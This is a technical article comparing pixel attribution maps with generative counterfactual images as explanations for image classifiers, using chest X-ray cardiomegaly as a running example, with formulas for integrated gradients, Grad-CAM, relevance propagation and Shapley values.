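# Counterfactual images from generative models compared with pixel attribution maps

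## What an attribution map and a counterfactual image show

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one or more categories, such as "cat", "truck" or "enlarged heart". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network until its answers fit a large set of labelled examples, but nobody can tell from those numbers why the network made a particular decision. Researchers have therefore built separate tools to explain a trained classifier's outputs. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, call such explanations post hoc, because they come from a separate method applied to the model, and local, because each covers a single prediction. Two common kinds are the attribution map and the counterfactual image. An attribution map (also known as a saliency map or heat map) scores each pixel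 or region by its contribution to the classifier's output. A counterfactual image is a slightly altered version of the original image that changes the classifier's output.

### The classifier and its decision boundary

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, so a chest X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values. A classifier is a function, usually written *f*, that turns this list into scores. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) trained a fairly typical classifier on about 198,000 X-rays from 51,000 patients. It outputs a probability for each of 14 findings, including cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Cardiomegaly is a good running example because doctors have a simple rule for it. They divide the width of the heart by the widest inner width of the chest, and a ratio above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart.

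Before the probability comes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. For a yes-or-no finding the conversion is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)),

so a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95 and a logit of −3 about 0.05. Many explanation methods work on the logit, since the probability hardly moves once it is near 0 or 1. A threshold then turns the probability into a decision. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, for instance, used a chest X-ray classifier with its outputs calibrated so that 50% was the cut-off. The images that land exactly on the threshold form the decision boundary. One can picture it as a surface running through the space of all possible images, with "enlarged heart" on one side and "no enlarged heart" on the other.

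### Two questions about one X-ray

Suppose the classifier gives a patient's X-ray a probability of 0.95 for cardiomegaly. A doctor might want to know which parts of the image supported that output, or what change to the image would have altered it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) assigns the first question to attribution methods and the second to counterfactuals.

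The simplest attribution map is the gradient, which colours each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Other methods cover or blur regions and record how the score changes. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, say such maps are meant to summarise where a network finds evidence for its prediction. In the slides for *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues call the gradient map "a sort of instantaneous counterfactual", since it gives the direction of pixel change that would most affect the label. The gradient covers only a tiny step from the original image, whereas a counterfactual image crosses the decision boundary.

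One would expect a good map for an enlarged heart to trace the heart's outline, because the outline determines the ratio. The maps that Singla and colleagues showed to 12 radiology residents mostly highlighted parts of the heart and missed its border. One resident wrote, "Not sure how it gauges not looking at the border". Another could see which areas of the image the system had used "but not how that means definite cardiomegaly".

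Even a map that traced the heart's border perfectly would not show what the classifier responds to there. It could equally be the heart's width, the sharpness of the edge, or the brightness of the tissue beside it. Two diseases that affect the same part of the chest can also produce much the same map. As Mertes and colleagues (2022) point out in *GANterfactual*, users have to work out for themselves why a highlighted region matters, and this is hardest when the relevant difference is one of texture.

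The counterfactual for the same X-ray shows the same chest with a smaller heart, and the classifier gives it a low probability of cardiomegaly. Singla and colleagues produced series of such images, running from a negative decision to a positive one, and measured the heart-to-chest ratio at both ends. On average, the ratio fell when they turned positive X-rays negative and rose when they did the reverse. The counterfactuals therefore show that a narrower heart goes with a lower score, while the attribution map doesn't show the direction of the relationship.

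But a counterfactual image shows only one way to cross the decision boundary, and a quite different change might have worked as well. If several things change at once, the viewer can't tell which of them moved the score. This happened in the same study, where 17 of the residents' comments on the counterfactual videos mentioned changes that have no bearing on heart size, such as changes in density and display settings. Singla and colleagues suspected that their classifier had picked up shortcuts, but said they would need more analysis to find out. A counterfactual image also gives no score to features that supported the original decision but didn't need to change for the decision to flip.

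### Why changing the pixels directly goes wrong

Counterfactual explanations did not start with images. The idea comes from philosophy, where David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, carried this over to automated decisions. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the standard example of a bank that refuses a loan: with a salary €5,000 higher and one outstanding loan fewer, the applicant would have got the money. To find such an explanation, one searches for the input x′ that minimises

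d(x, x′) + λ · ℓ(f(x′), y′).

Here x is the original input and y′ is the desired output. The first term is the distance from x, the second is a penalty for missing y′, and λ sets the balance between them.

This works reasonably well for a loan, because salary and debt each mean something on their own. The same search on the pixels of an X-ray, which have no meaning individually, usually produces an adversarial example, an image with changes that people barely notice but that alter the classifier's output. For example, each of the 65,536 pixels might affect the logit only weakly, by 0.02 for a change from black to white. If the effects simply add, shifting every pixel by one grey level out of 255, in whichever direction lowers the score, would reduce the logit by 65,536 × 0.02 / 255, or about 5. The probability of cardiomegaly would fall from 0.95 to roughly 0.10, while a radiologist would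 see the same enlarged heart as before.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this additive account, but there are competing explanations. In Freiesleben's summary of the debate, Christian Szegedy and colleagues placed adversarial examples in improbable regions that training and test images miss, while Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers use patterns that do predict the label but that people don't use. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an adversarial example may be quite an accurate picture of what the classifier responds to, even though it is no use to a human reader.

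From the start, Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as essentially "a counterfactual by a different name" and wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for natural images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, called it a paradox that the two share a formula, and argued that a counterfactual differs by changing features that people understand. Freiesleben distinguishes them partly by the true label, since only an adversarial example has to be misclassified. If the heart in the altered X-ray really is of normal width, the classifier's new answer is correct and the image is not an adversarial example.

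### Generators and latent space

The usual remedy is to search only among images that look real. Nearly all possible arrays of 65,536 brightness values look like static, and real chest X-rays occupy a tiny part of that space, called the data manifold. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) define the search as finding the x′ that minimizes d(x, x′), provided that f(x′) < 0 (the decision has flipped) and x′ lies on the manifold.

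Nobody has an equation for the manifold of chest X-rays. What people use in its place is a generator, a model that has learned to produce images of a certain kind, and they treat the images it can produce as the manifold. The generator *G* takes a fairly short list of numbers *z* and turns it into an image. The space of these lists is the latent space, in which a small move changes the image in an organised way. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets out the basic procedure. An encoder *E* finds the latent list for the original image, so that G(E(x)) ≈ x. Then one repeats the step

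z ← z + η · ∇f(G(z)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to z and η is a small step size, until the classifier's output reaches the target. (To lower the score, one subtracts.) The last z, put through the generator, gives the counterfactual image.

This helps because, by the chain rule, the latent gradient equals the pixel gradient multiplied by a matrix that describes how each pixel responds to each latent number. The multiplication removes any part of the pixel gradient that no small change in the latent numbers could produce, including much of the faint, scattered noise of an adversarial example. Cohen and colleagues describe their method as aiming for the exact opposite of an adversarial attack. They also found that the results depended on the size of the latent space. The changes for cardiomegaly were spotty with a large latent space, while with a smaller one the heart itself appeared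 to grow and shrink. With an even smaller one, the images lost details such as the ribs.

Using a generator does not rule out adversarial examples, however. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, cite several demonstrations of adversarial examples that lie on the manifold, so an image can look real and still flip the decision for no reason a person could recognise. Restricting the search to the generator's images does seem to make them harder to find. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), pixel attacks on an ordinary classifier succeeded on almost any image, while attacks in latent space did not become steadily more effective as they grew larger. The field has since moved from older generators to diffusion and flow-matching models, which make much better pictures, but Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in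 *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, report that gradient-based searches with the newer models often end in adversarial noise.

### Faithfulness, realism and truth

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the classifier actually responds to, and a realistic image can be unfaithful. Singla and colleagues compared their generator with CycleGAN, a general tool for translating one kind of image into another. CycleGAN's X-rays were more realistic, both on a standard measure and in the residents' ratings, but for cardiomegaly only 43% of them flipped the classifier's decision, compared with 91% for Singla and colleagues' generator. A flip counted only if the classifier's probability moved by more than 0.8. An image that doesn't change the decision can't explain what would change it. A high flip rate, meaning the share of attempts that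 change the decision, is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because adversarial examples also have a very high flip rate. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues even prefer an ugly counterfactual that correctly reveals the features the classifier uses to an attractive one that doesn't.

Agreement with experts is a poor substitute too. Cohen and colleagues tested maps for pneumothorax, air that has leaked in between the lung and the chest wall. One classifier did reasonably well, scoring an X-ray with the condition higher than one without it about 78% of the time, but the maps overlapped with the experts' outlines by only 1% to 3%. One of the two radiologists in the study suspected that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax "just because there is a chest tube", which is the treatment for it. If so, a faithful map should mark the tube and miss the experts' outline. The study could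 not determine whether the maps, the outlines or the classifier was at fault.

An explanation can be faithful to a classifier without being true of the disease. Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, state that they aim to explain what classifiers learn, not the true label. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, made cardiomegaly counterfactuals from healthy X-rays. In one the heart grew wider, as a doctor would expect, but in another a pacemaker appeared. Pacemakers don't enlarge hearts, but patients with heart disease often have them, and Atad and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned this association. If so, the pacemaker shows what the classifier learned rather than a feature of cardiomegaly. However, their generator was trained on the same kind of X-rays, so it might have added the pacemaker regardless of what the classifier had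 learned. The finding may also not apply to other classifiers, since Singla and colleagues found that pacemakers had minimal importance for theirs.

A counterfactual image shows how a classifier responds to a changed input, although the word "counterfactual" can sound like a claim about what would happen in the world. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* includes a photograph of a man whom a classifier labels "young". The label changes to "old" when his hair is made grey, but stays "young" when glasses are added instead. For a woman in the same set of pictures, grey hair was not enough to change the label. These results describe the classifier and are not evidence about ageing. Kelly and colleagues likewise treat counterfactuals in medicine as a way to audit a model, not to simulate disease.

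Some researchers do want to simulate a change in the patient. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) generate images of how a patient's X-ray would have looked if, for example, the patient had been older. Following Judea Pearl's theory of causation, they infer what is particular to this patient from the actual image, change one variable, and work out the new image with those particulars held fixed. Such an image can be a success even if no classifier changes its decision. It is hard to check because, as *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* notes, no one can produce a real patient with the altered anatomy.

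Researchers who compare attribution maps with counterfactual images disagree on four points. They disagree about which of the two more often matches what the classifier responds to, and about how to verify a match. A generator learns which features tend to go together, so some of the changes in a counterfactual may come from the generator and not from the classifier. Both kinds of explanation have trouble with features that have no single location, such as overall brightness, and with features that matter only in combination. People may also find an explanation clear and persuasive without getting better at predicting the classifier's output or catching its mistakes.

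## The case for attribution maps

The main argument for attribution maps is that they come from the classifier itself. To make one, a researcher needs only the trained classifier and the image. A counterfactual image usually requires a generator as well, which is another neural network and just as hard to inspect. Kelly and colleagues object that such methods "explain one black-box model using another". The pacemaker that appeared in one of Atad and colleagues' counterfactuals, for example, could have come from either model. Training a generator also takes a lot of data, which is often scarce in medicine. (Kelly and colleagues don't object to counterfactuals as such, and make their own without a generator.)

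Attribution maps are also quick to compute. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 attribution methods on up to eight image classifiers, and nine took less than 60 milliseconds per image. Many of the methods are deterministic, so two people who explain the same decision with the same settings get the same map.

### The input gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a classifier simple enough to read directly. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

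S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The size of each weight then shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image x₀ it behaves roughly like one, with weights

wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ, taken at x₀.

The map shows the absolute value of wᵢ at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image is in colour. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all of these values in a single backward pass.

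Attribution maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network only on labels for whole images, not on object locations, and then used its gradient maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winners, who had trained on marked object locations. But their own entry from the year before, which had also used marked locations, had an error rate of 50.0%.

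### Saturation, integrated gradients and completeness

The gradient goes wrong when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave this input blank, even though setting it to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, if the heart in an X-ray is so large that the classifier is already certain, making it slightly smaller changes nothing, and the gradient around the heart may be close to zero.

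Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, is to add up the gradient along a whole path instead of taking it at one point. The path starts at a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the feature, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The score for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, take x = 2 and x′ = 0, so that the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 as long as 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the path, and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by x − x′ = 2 gives a score of 1. The output also changes by f(2) − f(0) = 1.

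The two numbers agree because of a property called completeness. For any number of inputs, the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the image:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

Completeness gives the scores a unit. If the logit for cardiomegaly is 3 for a patient's X-ray and −1 for the baseline, the pixel scores must sum to 4, and a reader can say, for example, that the heart region accounts for 2.5 of the 4. A raw gradient map doesn't allow this. Completeness also helps check the calculation. In practice, the integral is approximated by an average over 20 to 300 points on the path, and if the scores don't add up to roughly the right total, the average needs more points.

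However, completeness only fixes the total. A method that gave all 4 units to one corner pixel would satisfy it too. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add other requirements. For example, an input the function doesn't depend on must get a score of zero, and two networks that compute the same function must get the same map. Only methods that integrate along a path meet all of these requirements, and the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. They chose this axiomatic approach because, in every experimental test they could think of, they couldn't tell whether a bad result was due to the map, the classifier, or the unnatural images used in the test. Axioms don't settle the matter either, and critics have since put forward randomisation tests and impossibility results. Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not address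 interactions between inputs.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy, and one of the most popular alternatives works on a coarser level. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern occurs. The last of these layers responds to fairly complex things such as parts of objects, and still keeps track of where they are. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, combines the feature maps of this layer in two steps. The first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the gradient of the class score y averaged over all Z cells of the grid:

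αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

The second adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps only the positive values:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

The method produces a small grid and stretches it to the size of the image. With a 7 by 7 grid and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide, so the map can locate a heart but not trace its border. The grid's values don't sum to the score, because the second step discards the negative ones. But the method needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it requires no change to the network.

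Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to find a fault in a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images of each. The classifier did well on other images from the same search but was only 82% accurate on the test images. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the search results 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. This is quite strong evidence that the maps are useful, since they pointed to a specific fault and correcting it helped. It is weaker evidence that the maps were faithful, because balancing the training images would probably have helped whatever the maps had shown.

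The same paper contains an early attempt at a counterfactual map. Reversing the sign of the gradient highlights the regions that count against a class, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the dog. Removing the dog should make the network more confident of "cat". However, the output is still a map and doesn't show what the photograph would look like without the dog.

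### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and divide it up backwards, one layer at a time. They call the amount that a neuron holds its relevance. The output neuron's relevance is the score f(x) itself, and the total has to stay the same in each layer until it reaches the pixels:

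f(x) = … = Σ R (layer l + 1) = Σ R (layer l) = … = Σ R (pixels).

To divide the relevance Rₖ of a neuron k, one looks at what each neuron i in the layer below contributed to it when the network classified the image. The contribution is zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ, the activation of neuron i times the weight of the connection. Neuron i then receives

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · zᵢₖ / Σₕ zₕₖ.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3 and two inputs, which contributed 4 and −1. The first receives 3 · 4/3 = 4 and the second 3 · (−1)/3 = −1, which together make 3. The minus sign means the second input counted against the decision. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* shows pixels in red if they favour a class and in blue if they contradict it.

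The rule produces enormous shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. The histopathology study limits this by adding a small constant, ε, to the size of the denominator in the final classification layer. With the study's ε = 1, the two inputs in the example would get 3 and −0.75. A quarter of the relevance would disappear, so in practice the total is only roughly constant.

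Bach and colleagues also point out that keeping the total constant doesn't guarantee a meaningful map. They construct a rule that preserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign, as if nothing in the image counted against the decision. Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function. This is a defect if the map is meant to explain only how outputs depend on inputs, but it might not be if the map is meant to explain how a particular network got to its answer.

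### Covering parts of the image

All of these methods need the network's gradients or internal layers, which the owner of a commercial medical classifier may not provide. Methods that cover parts of the image need only the outputs. The simplest is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It slides a grey square across the image, runs the classifier at each position and records how far the score falls. The resulting map is easy to interpret because each value comes from an actual experiment on the classifier. For this reason Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the standard for judging Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254, which is low but higher than for the older methods they tried.

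Occlusion has trouble when the image contains the same evidence twice. If either wheel is enough for the classifier to recognise a bus, covering one wheel makes little difference, so both get low scores. Covering several parts at once solves this. LIME, a method from 2016, divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour or texture. It makes many copies of the image with random sets of superpixels covered, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible. The linear model's weights are the patch scores. If the image is divided poorly, the scores will be poor too. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of brain scans in which LIME did poorly because the superpixels did not correspond to anything of medical interest.

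Shapley values, which come from game theory, use a more principled average. Imagine starting with every patch covered and uncovering them one by one in a random order. Each patch gets credit for the change in score at the moment it appears, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. For n patches this is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of patches that don't include i, and f(S) is the score when only the patches in S are visible. Shapley values are complete in the same sense as integrated gradients, but the two can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the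 entire path. With Shapley values each input gets ½, because the output rises only when the second of them arrives, whichever that is. They admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

People use patches instead of single pixels to reduce the number of combinations. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels, which can be ordered in 10,000! ways. Even 196 patches have about 10⁵⁹ combinations, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from a sample. KernelSHAP, for instance, does this by fitting a linear model, as LIME does.

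### ReX and minimal sufficient sets

ReX, a tool that Chockler and colleagues built, looks for a set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give its original label when all the other pixels are covered. No smaller part of the set may be enough on its own. This definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation. Finding such a set exactly would take far too long, so ReX approximates it.

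1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and tests every combination of covered and uncovered rectangles.
2. It gives each rectangle a degree of responsibility. In the account in *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that suffices by itself has a responsibility of 1, and a part that belongs to a smallest sufficient group of five has 1/5.
3. It divides the responsible rectangles again and repeats the test, until they contain fewer than 10 pixels or all have equal responsibility. If two rectangles are only sufficient together, it leaves one uncovered while dividing the other.
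4. It repeats all of this from 20 random starting divisions, averages the results and ranks the pixels.
5. It uncovers pixels in order of rank until the classifier returns the original label.

In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, ReX found that the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus". The front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. In a photograph of a starfish, ReX found four separate sets of pixels, each enough on its own for the label "starfish".

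With ResNet50, a common convolutional network, the pixel sets ReX found covered 3.3% of an ImageNet photograph on average. When Chockler and colleagues ranked pixels by the other methods' scores and uncovered them in the same way, they had to uncover 4.9% of the image for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME, 41% for integrated gradients and 67% for KernelSHAP. The comparison somewhat favours ReX, which was designed to find small sets. On a vision transformer, LIME did slightly better than ReX on another measure, how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as pixels are uncovered.

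A sufficient set is not always a necessary one. Uncovering the rear tyre gives "bus", but covering only the rear tyre may well leave "bus" too. ReX can therefore also search for what Kelly and colleagues call complete explanations, sets that are sufficient alone and whose removal changes the label. These tend to be larger. (This sense of "complete" has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients.)

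The table compares the methods. The times are Nishankar and colleagues' averages, except for ReX, which Chockler and colleagues timed on different hardware.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Stand-in for a missing feature | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps | None | 27 ms |
| Input gradient | Gradients | None | 32 ms |
| Relevance propagation (transformer version) | All layers | None | 57 ms |
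| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Baseline image | 480 ms |
| LIME | Outputs only | Covered superpixels | 1.5 s |
| ReX | Outputs only | Covered rectangles | About 6 s |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | Covered square | 11 s |

### The choice of baseline

Someone has to choose what represents absence in integrated gradients and all the covering methods, because the classifier doesn't supply it. The usual choice is black, which causes a problem when black is itself informative. On a chest X-ray, air looks dark, so the evidence for a pneumothorax is partly a dark gap beside the lung. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's result by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero when the pixel and the baseline are both black. The blackest part of the gap therefore gets zero attribution, however much the classifier relies on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the black baseline "often pathological"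 for this sort of reason. Covering has the opposite problem, because the classifier might treat a black square over a healthy lung as leaked air. The change in score would then reflect what the square added as well as what it hid.

The other difficulty is that these images are unlike those the classifier was trained on. An X-ray with black rectangles on it is off the data manifold, as are the faint, nearly black images at the start of the path in integrated gradients. Training does little to determine how a classifier responds to such images. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), by the developers of ReX, acknowledges that virtually every image ReX tests is of this kind. Maps therefore depend on assumptions about unrealistic images, much as counterfactuals depend on a generator's assumptions about realistic ones.

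The choice of baseline measurably affects how well integrated gradients performs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with the same classifier. A map scores higher if the classifier's confidence rises quickly when the top-ranked pixels are added and falls quickly when they are removed. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

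One reply from defenders of attribution maps is that all explanations of this kind involve a comparison, and it is better to make that comparison explicit. Sundararajan and colleagues note that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare it with a case where the cause was absent. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear which question the map answers. I think this is right, but an explicit baseline helps only if it corresponds to a question somebody has.

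A doctor may want to know why an X-ray looks abnormal compared with a healthy one, but rarely why it differs from an all-black image.

Some researchers therefore choose more meaningful baselines. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) compares microscope slides of tissue that contain a tumour with patches from slides that don't. The map then shows what separates the two classes, which brings it closer to a counterfactual. Others avoid relying on a single baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, a method that averages integrated gradients over many baselines, usually real images from the training data. The average depends less on any one choice, but it takes more computation, and if the baselines are a random sample, the map is no longer strictly deterministic. A generator can also fill in the covered regions, but this again requires a second model.

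Chockler and colleagues defend covering more directly. Objects in real photographs often block the view of other objects without altering the pixels that remain visible, so they consider a partly covered photograph a valid input. To test ReX on such images, they pasted patches onto ImageNet photographs. When the classifier was ResNet50, 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patches. This only partly answers the objection, because they placed the patches so that the classifier's label stayed the same, which leaves out cases where a patch acts as evidence. A photograph with one patch is also much less strange than the final images in ReX's search, where more than 95% of the picture may be missing.

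How much this matters probably depends on the images. *3D ReX* (2025) cites a finding that, on brain scans with tumours, ReX's explanations matched human outlines well when it covered regions with black. Much of a brain scan is already black, so black may be less disruptive there than in a photograph. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* even uses the problem to learn about the classifier, since one that needs only a few pixels on a blank background seems to be robust to unfamiliar images. But if a classifier needs many pixels, it could be using evidence from all over the image, or blank regions could simply be disrupting it.

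### Current methods and vision transformers

Attribution is still widely used. Rahman and colleagues, who reviewed about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025, report that medical imaging relies mostly on post hoc methods, and complain that researchers often pick one "without considering underlying caveats". *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) still uses integrated gradients with a uniformly black baseline and 50 to 300 steps, much as Sundararajan and colleagues recommended in 2017. Integrated gradients also has many variants. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists some that change the path, such as Blur-IG, which progressively blurs the image, and Guided IG, which favours points where the gradient is low. Another variant, IDGI, reduces noise by giving more weight to large gradients.

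Most recent work, however, concerns vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications. A typical vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. Its layers then mix information between the tokens by attention, a set of weights that determine how much each token takes from every other. In the original design, an additional class token collects the information for the final decision. This architecture violates some of the assumptions behind older methods. *HiLRP* (2026) points out, for example, that Grad-CAM needs a final grid of features whose positions still correspond to positions in the image.

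Nishankar and colleagues tested how well the methods carry over from one network to another, using 1,000 photographs, one convolutional network and seven transformers of different designs. They checked whether the highest point of each map fell inside a box around the object, which a random point would do about 60% of the time. Grad-CAM succeeded on 98% of the photographs with the convolutional network and 93% with a standard transformer, but only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. They suggest that EfficientViT-B2's features are spread so evenly over the grid that the peak lands in the wrong place. Across all eight networks, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a method's success on one network does not reliably predict its success on another.

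They also found that the box test is too easy. When they measured the share of each map's weight that fell within the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 60% on any network. A map with much of its weight elsewhere could still be faithful, since a classifier may use the background, but these figures make it hard to treat a heat map as an outline of the object.

Chockler and colleagues' results for Grad-CAM on a transformer look much worse. They had to uncover 63% of the image, in the order Grad-CAM ranked it, before the classifier gave the original label again. The two studies used different transformers and measures, but the choice of layer may also have contributed. In a standard transformer, only the class token feeds into the final decision, so the last grid of patch tokens receives no gradient, and Nishankar and colleagues had to apply Grad-CAM slightly earlier in the network.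 Using the wrong layer can produce a poor map even if the classifier is good.

Methods designed for transformers avoid some of these problems. Attention rollout multiplies attention weights across all layers to trace how much each patch contributes to the class token. Nishankar and colleagues found its maps very stable but diffuse. AttnLRP extends relevance propagation to attention, but its published rules cover only the standard design, so Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to just one of their seven transformers. *HiLRP* is an attempt to extend relevance propagation to more designs. Cutting the image into patches also leaves artificial patterns in pixel-level maps. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting the gradient into components and keeping those that remain stable, which gives finer maps than scoring whole patches.

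*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) introduces BiCAM, which marks patches that count against a class as well as those that support it. The study tested BiCAM by removing all 196 patches one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measuring the gap between the two confidence curves. On ImageNet the gap was 0.38 for BiCAM, 0.34 for relevance propagation and 0.27 for attention rollout. The study removed patches by setting them to zero, so the ranking of the methods also depends on a choice of baseline.

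## The case for counterfactuals made by generative models

Lang and colleagues point out that a heat map can show which areas of an image to change to affect its classification, but not how to change them. A counterfactual image shows the change itself. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, give the example of a photo booth that rejects someone's ID photo. If the booth displayed a heat map highlighting the mouth, the customer would still have to guess whether to stop smiling, close their mouth or wipe off their lipstick. A counterfactual would be the same photo with, say, the mouth closed, which the customer could copy.

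Anyone who can run the classifier can measure a counterfactual's effect by feeding in the altered image and reading off the new score. This makes the counterfactual an experiment on the classifier. Occlusion and ReX are also experiments, but they use partly covered images. Supporters of generative counterfactuals want the same kind of measurement on images that look like real X-rays.

Counterfactuals may be most useful when nobody knows which part of an image the classifier should use. Doctors expect a cardiomegaly classifier to use the heart, so they can at least check whether an attribution map highlights it. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with models that predict future risk, such as whether a patient will die within five years. No particular region of the X-ray is the right one for that prediction, and a highlighted patch of lung gives a doctor little information. A counterfactual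 image is more informative because it shows how that patch would have to look for the predicted risk to fall.

Tests on real photographs, with no generator involved, also provide some evidence. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many counterfactuals for a classifier that labels faces "young" or "old" added a frown when changing young to old. They then photographed a person before and after frowning, without altering the scene, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. Other counterfactuals suggested that their smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. It classified an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence. The researchers hand-picked the findings they tested, so these demonstrations show that a counterfactual can lead to a correct discovery, but not how often it does.

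### The search problem

Most of the methods are attempts to solve, at least roughly, the same problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M.

Here f is a score that is positive when the classifier makes the original decision, such as the logit for cardiomegaly, and M is the data manifold. The distance d should be measured along M, so that the path from x to x′ passes through realistic images.

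In practice, a generator g stands in for M, and Zaher and colleagues describe the images it can produce as a surface inside the space of all pixel arrays. If the latent space has d dimensions and the images have D pixels, with d much smaller than D, this surface is d-dimensional, provided g is smooth and no latent direction is redundant. The search can't leave the surface, so it misses any real detail the generator did not learn to produce.

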